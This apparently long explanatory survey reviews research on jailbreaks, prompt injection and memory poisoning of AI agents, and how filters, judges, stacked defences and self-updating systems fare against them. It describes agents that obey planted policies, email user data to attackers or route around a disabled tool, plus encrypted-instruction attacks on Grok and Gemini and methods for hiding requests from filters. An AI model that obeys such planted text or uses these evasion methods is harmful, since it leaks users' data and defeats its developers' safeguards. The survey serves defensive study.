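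Each attack ran over four sessions. In the first, a user asked the agent to find the company's rules and save them. Two harmless sessions followed. In the last, the user asked the agent to draft a project update, and the attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address. The agent lost its conversation history between sessions but kept its memory, and it could still search the documents.

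Leong ran this attack on each of nine open-weight models 40 times with no defence and 40 times with each of the six defences, for a total of 2,520 attacks. The other half of the study's 5,040 runs were controls without an attack. Two models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, behaved differently when Leong retested them, so the table also gives the rates without them.

| Defence | How it works | Success, nine models | Success, seven models |
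|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Query trimming | Removes irrelevant parts of the user's message | 88.9% | 100% |
| Query classifier | Checks the user's message for known injection patterns | 88.9% | 100% |
| Document classifier | Applies the same check to each retrieved document | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small judge model | Asks a language model whether each document is malicious | 88.9% | 100% |
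| Security rules | Tells the agent not to email addresses the user hasn't given | 77.8% | 100% |
| No recall tool | Stops the agent from reading its saved notes | 11.1% | 0% |

The two input filters failed because they checked only the user's message, which was harmless, and the fake policy arrived through the document search. A better classifier in the same position would also have failed. The shop would have this problem if it filtered its customers' messages but not what its suppliers sent.

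The document classifier and the small judge did receive the policy, and they let it through every time. Their developer had built the classifier from only 60 examples, and the attacks among them didn't resemble a policy memo in formal language. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters, but a judge with 7 billion did no better.

Stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged the malicious policy in all 50 trials and wrongly flagged none of the 50 harmless documents they received. The result is promising but narrow, because all 50 trials used the same malicious document, the harmless ones came from a pool of ten, and Leong didn't use these judges inside a running agent.

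The written security rules had no effect on any of the seven models with reproducible results. Whether such rules work may depend on the model, because in a separate test GPT-5.1 obeyed a similar prohibition in all 50 runs while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini ignored it in all 50.

Removing the recall tool did not require recognising the attack, and eight of the nine models then sent nothing to the attacker. The agents had saved the policy in their notes but could read only the titles, so the notes did not give them the attacker's address in the last session. The ninth model, QwQ-32B, had drafted the email but declined to send it when there was no defence. Without the recall tool, it searched the company's documents, found the original policy and followed it in all 40 runs.

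QwQ-32B did not repeat this later, but other models did something similar. In a further test on Amazon's cloud service, models from Mistral, OpenAI and Z.AI got round the missing tool in 39, 22 and 13 runs respectively, out of 40 each. GPT-5.1 did so in 74 of 99 runs, but in none of 285 when Leong also removed the document search. Leong collected the GPT-5.1 runs before fixing a fault in the tool that saved memories, so the exact rates are uncertain, but every success in the logs went through the document search. A defence therefore has to block every route the model could use to reach the planted text.

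### When a test ends too early

A planted instruction can also look harmless because a test never meets its condition. Leong gave the same task to 29 commercial models. GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's address in all 40 of its runs and never sent it an email. However, the user had asked only for a draft and GPT-5.4 sent no emails to anyone, so this isn't evidence that it resisted the instruction.

Leong then changed the last request to supply the project news and ask the agent to send the update. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. Two other models that had scored zero, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 5 and 6 of 20 runs.

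For those two models, the wording of the stored note seems to have mattered. When it was a plain order to forward emails, they obeyed in 11 of 17 runs. In the other 23 runs, the note contained a request for verification or a warning of a possible attack, or left out the address, and the models never obeyed. The models wrote these notes themselves, so the more cautious runs may have differed in other ways. Still, if an assistant records its doubts about a document along with the contents, its later sessions can take those doubts into account.

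### What it costs to limit memory

Leong did not measure how removing the recall tool affects tasks that require memory. With the tool removed, the models still attempted the harmless email in every control run of the main test, but that email didn't require them to remember anything. Under attack, however, Qwen2.5-72B stopped in all 40 final sessions without attempting the email, because the list of its notes included an instruction to use the missing tool.

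The loss might be small for the kettle shop. A customer who said last week that she has an induction hob would have to say so again, or might be recommended a kettle that won't heat on it. But an assistant that manages a project for months would become much less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving notes freely makes agents better at long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. *Trojan Hippo Bench* reports that the drawbacks of four memory defences vary widely and can rule them out for some tasks.

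Narrower limits may keep more of the benefit. Leong tried a filter that lets the agent read its notes but removes forwarding instructions and any email address that the user hasn't given in the current message. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on three models. But the filter relies on recognisable patterns, so an attacker could probably get past it by disguising the address. It would also block some legitimate requests, such as a standing instruction to copy a colleague into every update.

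Watching for suspicious sequences of actions has the same difficulty. An agent that reads a note and then sends an email might be leaking data, or it might have looked up a client's preferred greeting. In related work that Leong cites, monitors for this sequence flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless cases, depending on the model.

Limits on what an assistant stores are no easier to get right. Pulipaka and colleagues added a system-prompt warning against saving memories from outside documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro then stored no false preferences, but GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of them. A more carefully optimised warning reduced Kimi's rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to that warning. With either warning, the models could still save what users directly asked them to remember.

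Asking the user to approve each new memory, as Rehberger suggested, relies less on the model's judgement. It works best for notes that are obviously false, such as an age of 102, but a busy office worker might well approve a plausible company policy. If the mistake is discovered later, deleting one note may not be enough, since four of Leong's nine models usually saved the planted material under more than one title. One of them kept the attacker's address in a separate note, so deleting the policy would not have removed it.

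## How techniques combine, and what stacked defences add

An attack on a deployed system usually has to get past more than one safeguard. Suppose the kettle shop's input filter blocks any message containing the word "discount", and its chatbot has learned to refuse discounts. A customer who misspells the word gets past the filter, but the chatbot still recognises the request and refuses it. Another customer asks the chatbot to play a generous market trader, which might work on the chatbot, but the filter blocks the message because it contains the word. A customer who combines the misspelling with the role-play could get past both safeguards.

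Other combinations target the same safeguard twice. If the customer asks the market trader to reply in a limerick, both the persona and the verse make the chatbot less likely to refuse, but neither helps get past the filter. Adding another technique against the same safeguard may still help. Chowdhury and colleagues found that parts of a role-play prompt with little effect alone could have a large effect together, but Shida and colleagues gained nothing by adding a persona to their strongest pair of tricks.

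| Technique | What it mainly gets past | What may still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct override and role-play | Safety training | A filter that recognises the prompt or the forbidden reply |
| Multi-turn erosion | Filters that check one message at a time and, in some models, safety training | A filter that reads the whole conversation, or one that recognises the reply |
| Obfuscation | Input filters | The model's own refusal, once it has understood the text |
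| Delayed trigger | Checks that run only when the text arrives | Limits on what the model can do later |

The divisions are rough, because a cipher can get past safety training as well as a filter, and emoji in a model's answer affect the output filter instead.

Adding a technique can also make an attack weaker. Luo and Han tried three well-known role-play prompts, including DAN, on 100 forbidden requests, with five attempts at each. On GPT-4o, none of the requests succeeded with the prompts, while 7% succeeded when asked plainly. On Claude Sonnet 4, 1% succeeded with the best of the three prompts, compared with 5% when asked plainly. Luo and Han think that developers have trained newer models against these fixed personas. If so, adding a famous prompt to a subtle request makes the chatbot more likely to refuse it.

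### Students who mixed their techniques

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded which techniques people combine when they can choose freely. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from drawing out biased statements to extracting a secret word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages each. Of these conversations, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

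The researchers then labelled every conversation with the techniques it contained. The table groups those techniques into broad kinds, and a conversation that mixed several kinds counts in several rows.

| Kind of technique | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrases discovered by computer in earlier research | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Poisoned context, including multi-turn erosion | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
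| Role-play and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Distraction and overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals, including direct override | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Role-play was the most popular technique, appearing in 51% of conversations, compared with 46% for conflicting goals, but it worked only slightly more often than average. Obfuscation was the least successful technique. That makes sense if the students were attacking the model without a separate filter, because obfuscation then has little to evade, and a small model may fail to decode the request.

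Most conversations mixed techniques, but mixing didn't clearly help. Judging from the table, successful conversations that used any technique combined 1.8 kinds on average, and failed ones combined 1.9. The most effective pair of individual techniques was combining a harmful aim with a legitimate one and planting text that the model would treat as part of the earlier conversation, which worked in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But planted text succeeded 31.1% of the time across all its uses in combination, so pairing it with a legitimate aim brought no visible gain. Gradual erosion used alone did slightly better than the best pair, working in 12 of 36 conversations (33%).

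These comparisons can't show whether combining techniques helps. A student might have tried a mixture only after something simpler had failed, which would make mixtures look weaker than they are. The tasks also varied in difficulty, and students succeeded 48% of the time on the easiest one. A fair test would assign techniques at random and use the same tasks for every technique.

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could detect the attacks. They gave it the user's messages from 91 of the conversations in which an attack had succeeded, leaving out attacks on the system prompt because the user's intent was often unclear. GPT-5 identified 65.9% of the 91 as jailbreak attempts. When its instructions included the researchers' classification of techniques, it identified 78.0%. There were 18 conversations that it missed both times.

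GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. On average it identified 22% of the broad kinds present in a conversation, or 26% when given the classification. A detector can evidently detect an attack without recognising how it works, which is encouraging for defence against mixed techniques. However, all 91 conversations were attacks, so it is unclear whether the classification made GPT-5 better at telling attacks from harmless chats or just made it flag more conversations of every kind.

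### What a disguise costs the attacker

An elaborate jailbreak might get past the safeguards and still produce a poor answer. A model that has to decode a cipher, stay in character and reply in an odd format may make more mistakes on the question itself. The kettle customer gains nothing by extracting a price in code if the chatbot has miscalculated it.

Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic cite a 2025 study of eight attacks on older models, in which the tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%. If the tax were reliably high, defenders could worry less about complicated combinations. Zhu and colleagues tested whether it still applies to stronger models.

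The researchers used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which relied on ciphers. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed systems, and some stacked several techniques. They applied the jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice biology questions and five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the larger Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The questions were harmless, so the models would answer them with or without a jailbreak, which let the researchers compare the scores. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

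When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. These are relative losses, so a model that drops from 60% to 40% correct has lost a third. In absolute terms, the average drop was 20.4 percentage points for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

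Much of the difference came from the larger models being better at reading ciphers. Jailbreaks without a cipher, such as role-play, barely reduced the performance of models from Sonnet 4 upwards.

The jailbreaks still reduced accuracy more on harder questions. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. Jailbreaks that added more text to the question also tended to reduce accuracy more, which suggests that stacking techniques makes the model less capable. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average.

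A better attack can avoid most of this loss of accuracy. The complex ciphers that got past Anthropic's classifier most often, in 52% to 92% of cases, also reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. But an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking finds text that misleads the classifier and leaves the question unchanged. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts past the classifier, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting by only 2%.

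Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe. Their evidence comes from one company's models and from harmless questions, and most of their 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The advice still seems right, because jailbreaks degraded answers least on the most capable model, whose answers would also be the most useful to an attacker.

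### Encrypted instructions in Grok and Gemini

*Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), published in August by the security firm Adversa AI, describes an attack on two commercial assistants that combines a disguise with a delay. The instructions are strongly encrypted, so the filter can check only unreadable characters. A model can often read a simple cipher unaided, but it has to run a program to decrypt this kind of text. The instructions therefore take effect later, when the assistant has decrypted them with its code-running tool. They then reach the model as the output of its own program, which Adversa AI believes the model treats with less suspicion than text from a web page.

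The attack on xAI's Grok was a prompt injection. The researchers planted the encrypted text on a web page and asked Grok to summarise the page, as an ordinary user might. Grok then sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from that conversation to a server the researchers controlled, with no on-screen warning.

Against Google's Gemini, the method was a jailbreak, because the researchers sent the encrypted text themselves. Gemini produced weapons-related content that its filters normally block, and it encrypted its answer. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) points out that the method therefore defeated the safeguards on both the input and the output. A second filter adds no protection here if it also depends on reading the text.

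Grok leaked data but Gemini did not. Rony Utevsky, who led the research, told The Register (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*) that Gemini's tool for running code can't reach outside websites. That restriction worked without any need to detect the attack. Utevsky also said that filters inspect one piece of text at a time, whereas the harmful meaning may appear only when a program combines the pieces.

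Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not reply to two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) found that Grok was still leaking data when the article was published the next day. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to The Register.

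Adversa AI never reported the Gemini attack to Google, because Google's vulnerability reporting programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the attack worked on Gemini much less often than in June. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model, or both.

Adversa AI, which sells a product that defends against such attacks, gives no figures for how often this one succeeds, but the demonstrations show that the method worked on real products. Most of the firm's advice concerns what an assistant may do after it has read untrusted text. It recommends processing such text somewhere with no access to tools or passwords, and asking the user before the assistant contacts a new address. It suggests sending encrypted passages that come with decryption instructions for review, rather than automatically blocking them all.

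### When two filters miss the same attacks

Developers also combine defences, hoping one layer will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes.

Suppose the kettle shop has an input filter and an output filter, and each misses 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first filter. If the filters' errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of those 100, so only 10 attacks succeed, or 1% of the total. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second one stops none of the 100, and the shop is no safer than it was with one filter. The general rule is:

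share that gets past both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the second filter misses 40 of the 100 attacks that the first lets through, the pair misses 4% of all attacks. Filters with opposite weaknesses can miss less than 1%, because the second might catch nearly everything that gets past the first. The shop needs to test the second filter on attacks that have already beaten the first, because its overall miss rate of 10% doesn't show how many of those it will miss.

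Stacking filters can increase false positives. If each of two filters wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, the pair blocks between 2% and 4% of them, depending on how many of those mistakes overlap.

### What CASCADE found about combining defences

In September 2026, Luo and Han used a framework called CASCADE to test combinations of defences against one attack at a time. They chose five effective and varied attacks from a set of 19 that work in a single message. They used 15 defences of three types: input filters, changes to the user's message (such as an added safety reminder), and output filters that read both the request and the reply. They set aside the combinations that most damaged the model's ordinary answers, then measured how much the rest reduced the success of the five attacks.

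Most of these tests used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are old and easy to jailbreak, so a defence could show a large effect. The last column of the table estimates what each combination would have achieved if the defences' errors were independent.

| Combination | Reduction from the first alone | Reduction from the second alone | Reduction from both | Estimate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 54.0% | 79.9% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
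| Output filters Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 67.0% | 70.8% | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| A perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2, both on the input | 19.2% | 54.0% | 69.6% | 62.8% |
| A pair of input filters and a pair of output filters | 82.3% | 83.7% | 94.6% | 97.1% |

The estimates are rough, because the reductions are averages over five attacks and each attack had several tries at every request. Even so, three of the four combinations did worse than independence would predict. In the last row, 5.4% of the attacks' original success remained, nearly twice the estimated 2.9%.

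The perplexity filter was weak alone, but it added more to Prompt Guard 2 than its own score of 19.2% suggests, probably because the two caught different attacks. Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier for detecting malicious prompts. The perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is as ordinary language, so it can catch the near-gibberish that some automated attacks add to a request.

Defences that changed the user's message helped much less than filtering, reducing attack success by between 2% and 30%, alone or together. A sequence of three changes did worse than the best sequence of two. Order also mattered, since giving the model examples of refusals and then a safety reminder reduced success by 30.5%, while the reverse order reduced it by 21.9%. Adding a fourth output filter to the best three added little, raising the reduction from 86.7% to 87.6%.

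Spreading filters over two stages blocked only slightly more attacks than filtering inputs alone, but it did less damage to ordinary answers. Three input filters reduced attack success by 94.2%, compared with 94.6% for two input filters and two output filters. The two-stage version lowered the quality score of ordinary answers by 7.8% rather than 9.9%, though it needed somewhat larger filters.

The strongest combination that Luo and Han recommend uses five filters and a safety reminder. It reduced attack success by 97.4%, but made each reply about two seconds slower. They also recommend using only the first pair of input filters in the table, which needs about a sixth as much memory for its models and causes no noticeable delay.

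Luo and Han then tested their recommendations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 harmful requests from a different set. The strongest combination reduced attack success by 100% and 96.3% respectively, and the small pair by 90.4% and 84.8%. Of 250 harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, the strongest combination wrongly blocked about 8% on each model and the small pair 1.2%, while none were blocked without a defence. Luo and Han attribute most of the extra refusals to extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. A shop that only needs to protect its discounts might reasonably prefer the small pair.

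CASCADE did not test multi-turn erosion or delayed triggers. A filter that stops 95% of single-message attacks could do much worse against an attack spread across several polite questions. Luo and Han also chose attacks that worked against models with no added defences, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks designed to defeat a particular defence.

### An attack built for the whole pipeline

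*STACK*, a study by McKenzie and colleagues, tested a model behind an input classifier and an output classifier, using requests related to catastrophic misuse. Three ordinary attacks had a 0% success rate, while a staged attack designed to defeat the pipeline as a whole succeeded 71% of the time. A version prepared without any access to the target pipeline still succeeded 33% of the time.

The 0% correctly measured how the pipeline handled those three attacks, but it was a poor guide to what a more determined attacker could do. The calculation for the shop's two filters has the same problem. Even if their errors are independent, 10 of the 1,000 attacks get past both, so an attack picked at random from the thousand has a 1% chance of success. But a customer who finds one of those ten can reuse it on every kettle in the shop until someone notices.

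## Why defences built from known attacks fall behind

The claim that a defence built from known attacks must trail new ones rests on five premises:

1. A defence learns from a finite set of attacks.
2. People can express one meaning in very many ways.
3. The filter is usually weaker than the model it guards.
4. Attackers can observe the defence and adapt.
5. False positives limit how strict the defence can be.

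Some people conclude from these premises that there will always be some message that gets past such a defence. Others conclude that the defence is always late, because each new technique works until the defender has collected examples of it. A milder conclusion is that the defence is late but hard to beat. New techniques get through, but they take so much work to find, and the defender repairs the gap so quickly, that few attackers gain much.

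The kettle shop's owner loses only a few pounds if a trick for getting discounts takes a month to find and works for a day, but might as well have no filter if the trick takes five minutes to find and works for a month.

### A finite set of examples

Trained filters can miss many attacks even when the techniques are old. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on techniques that had been public for years. Meta's Prompt Guard caught every use of two well-known role-play prompts but none of the requests written in Base64. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 request but only 49% of the attacks using one role-play prompt and 65% of those using the other, even though it could also check the model's replies.

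More examples would narrow these gaps, but no collection can be complete. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DoubtProbe* that the range of possible jailbreaks is open-ended and changes quickly, so a filter fitted to past attacks may lag behind new ones. Such a filter may also learn accidental features of its examples, such as a phrase that many of them share.

A filter trained on a finite set of examples can still recognise cases outside that set, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers did. The content of the examples also matters. If the shop trains an output filter on many ways of granting a discount, the filter may catch a discount whichever trick produced it. Because the training set is finite, nobody can guarantee that the filter will catch everything, but we can't work out how often it will fail from that alone.

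### One meaning, many wordings

Suppose a customer's request has ten important words, and each has five possible forms, counting the original. That makes 5^10 versions, or nearly 10 million, before the customer tries another language, a story or a cipher, so the shop could never collect them all.

A filter may not need to see every version of an attack, because most versions have a lot in common. A filter that has learned the features they share can block millions of them. Versions without those features are harder to block, such as a plain request that a customer has rewritten as a limerick.

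In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single example of a jailbreak technique. For each of six techniques, including ciphers, Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking, they took one successful attack and had a language model write 1,000 imitations with different harmful aims. They then retrained an input filter on the imitations and on harmless messages. The shop could do the same with a limerick it found in last night's logs, by generating limericks about toasters, irons and everything else it sells.

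The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three target models. Peng and colleagues also tested variants the filter had never received, such as attacks that used a different cipher or added an extra trick to the original one. The success rate of these variants fell by a factor of more than 15. When the filter was trained on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks in the two groups combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after training with the full set of imitations.

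A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block, also worked well on the original techniques but did much worse than the retrained filter on the variants. One would expect this if the patterns captured an attack's wording while the retrained filter captured more of its structure.

The retrained filter blocked hardly any more harmless messages than before, which may be partly because the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of harmless chats. A more important limitation is that Peng and colleagues chose the attack variants in advance. A real attacker could keep changing the attack until it got past the new filter, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who knew how the system learned might exploit that knowledge. Their results still weaken the argument that attacks can be worded in too many ways to defend against, because the defender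 has to learn families of attacks rather than individual messages. Companies retrain deployed filters after a jailbreak, as Anthropic did with a classifier for Fable 5.

### A filter weaker than its model

The shop's filter has to process every message, so the owner has good reason to choose a small, cheap model. The chatbot may then understand a cipher or an obscure dialect that the filter can't. This resembles mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend beyond what its safety training covers, except that here the abilities and the safeguard belong to different models.

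A bigger filter would help with many of these cases, but theorists have argued that some limits would remain. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that judge text by its meaning. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Language models can read and write programs, so no filter could correctly sort every program they handle into harmful and harmless.

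Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They cite the difficulty of detecting malware as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. But antivirus software is useful even though it misses some malware, so this argument doesn't show that filters are futile.

Their other main result covers texts of limited length, and concerns filters that check only the model's reply. It makes three assumptions:

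- The model can put its reply into any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the reply, and the filter doesn't know the code.
- If a reply is forbidden, a coded version is also forbidden when the user can decode it.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that such a filter must either allow every reply or block every reply. Suppose the shop allows "The kettle is blue" and forbids "You can have it for £28". A customer could have told the chatbot to use a code that swaps these two sentences. The filter can't rule this out, so it has to block the sentence about the blue kettle, which might mean the forbidden discount. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed sentence, so the filter has to block those too.

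The proof works because it requires the filter to be certain. A real filter only has to judge what is likely, and hardly anyone who asks about the colour of a kettle has arranged a secret price code. The customer also has to explain the code to the chatbot, so a filter that reads both sides of the conversation might catch the explanation.

In 2023 it was also doubtful that a model could reliably apply any encoding a user described. Glukhov and colleagues noted that tools for running programs could remove this limitation. In Adversa AI's attack on Gemini, the assistant encrypted its own forbidden answer, which is close to the situation in the proof.

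A more powerful filter wouldn't escape these results, because what it lacks is knowledge of the code. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result that does depend on the filter having less computing time than the model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver has to calculate

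*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

This means squaring the number *r* and keeping the remainder after dividing by *n*, then doing the same to the result, *t* times in all. The number *n* is the product of two secret primes.

In a small example with *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 55, ten rounds of squaring give 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11 and can use a shortcut. The exponent, 2^10, is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 40. Calculating 2^24 mod 55 also gives 16, with about half as many multiplications. If *t* is a billion and the primes are the size used in real encryption, the shortcut takes a few thousand steps and the slow route takes a billion. Extra computers don't help much, because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

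In the proof, the attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The result looks like random data, so the attacker can hide it in the small, arbitrary choices of an ordinary message, such as whether to write "buy" or "purchase". The model extracts the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that must finish much sooner than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the message from an innocent one.

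Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent messages, there is an attacker and a model for which every filter much faster than the model fails in this way. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe. They also prove versions in which the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key. These versions hold even against much more powerful filters.

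The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but the shop's chatbot is probably very different. The model in the proof checks every message for a hidden puzzle and spends a long time solving any it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. Graves's tests showed that real models rarely follow hidden instructions unaided.

Ball and colleagues reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum using a weakness people had considered theoretical. Such cases are a good reason not to promise that a filter is secure, but they aren't evidence that current chatbots have the weakness the proof describes.

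The same model also answers the hidden request in plain language, so an output filter could still catch the £28. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters, which applies when harm is itself hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, which is much harder to recognise than a discount on a kettle. In such cases, a model could produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more time than the model.

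These theorems support the view that a filter outside the model can't guarantee safety. They don't show how often a real filter will fail or how much work an attacker will need, and they don't cover probes that read the model's internal activity after it has decoded a message. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where people use access controls and monitor users because they don't expect any single barrier to be perfect.

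### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted against the defence it faces. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

In one of the automated attacks, a language model had up to 800 attempts to write a text that worked. Each attempt received a score for how close it had come, and the model used its best attempts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes that attracted more than 500 people.

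The table shows seven of the twelve defences, which the researchers tested on prompt injections against AI assistants. The fixed attack is a standard template not adjusted to the defence. Newer models have since replaced both models shown.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
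| Spotlighting | Marks the text to be trusted | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard | Trained classifier | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | Trained classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Checks whether the assistant acts the same way without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 71% |
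| PIGuard | Trained classifier | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported success rate of 2%, which rose to 96%. Data Sentinel, which tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key, reportedly missed almost no attacks, but it failed in every case. StruQ, another defence based on training, also failed every time.

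Only two of the twelve defences faced jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Robust Prompt Optimization, which adds a tuned safety instruction, let through 98% of them. Circuit breakers let through 100%, compared with the 3.8% their developers had reported.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested a new filter with that model and that attack would get a perfect score, whatever the filter did. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model.

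Some of the defences made attacks harder. Among the attacks that eventually worked on Gemini, the median number of attempts was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. But an automated attacker can easily make 46 attempts. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those the search had found. It succeeded mostly by rewording old ideas, so new strategies alone don't explain why the defences failed.

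Human contestants did even better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 test scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. The automated search received the filters' confidence scores, and nobody closed an account after repeated failures. The researchers were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight prompt-injection defences tested. It argues for combining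 different kinds of evidence, such as where a text came from, because raising one detector's score on a fixed test usually doesn't make that detector harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The attack triggered many flags while the researchers were developing it, which would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. The paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, therefore recommends monitoring many conversations together as well as checking each one.

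### Defences that keep learning

Defences can also adapt. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 update themselves after attacks, and they differ mainly in what they store. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) stores a model's internal states from past attacks and compares each new message with them. GuardrailAgent stores past prompts, examples of forbidden replies, and summaries of techniques from newly published research. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026), a language model writes a rule after each successful attack. The rule describes how the request was disguised rather than its harmful subject, so it can apply to other requests disguised the same way.

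These systems can learn quickly. Hu and Hooi began with no rules and sent attacks to a Gemini 3 Flash model in batches of 20. After the first batch, the success rate of each of the four kinds of attack fell to near zero. GuardrailAgent also began one test with nothing stored, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after an average of about 90 attack prompts.

However, a system can learn from an attack only if the attack is detected. If GuardrailAgent's input check misses an attack but its output check catches the reply, the system can learn from the mistake. If both checks miss the attack, the system may learn nothing until the technique appears in a public dataset or paper. Hu and Hooi's system similarly depends on a model to judge whether each attack has succeeded, and the attacks that fool this model are the ones the system most needs to learn from.

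The tests were also fairly easy. Chang and colleagues mainly used established attacks on three weakly protected models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hu and Hooi report that their defence held up against combined disguises designed to avoid its rules, but they didn't test multi-turn attacks or AI agents. Their system makes about three times as many model calls and takes 43% longer to reply. Leng and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 98% in one place and an average of 85% in another, so it is hard to tell how well their system works.

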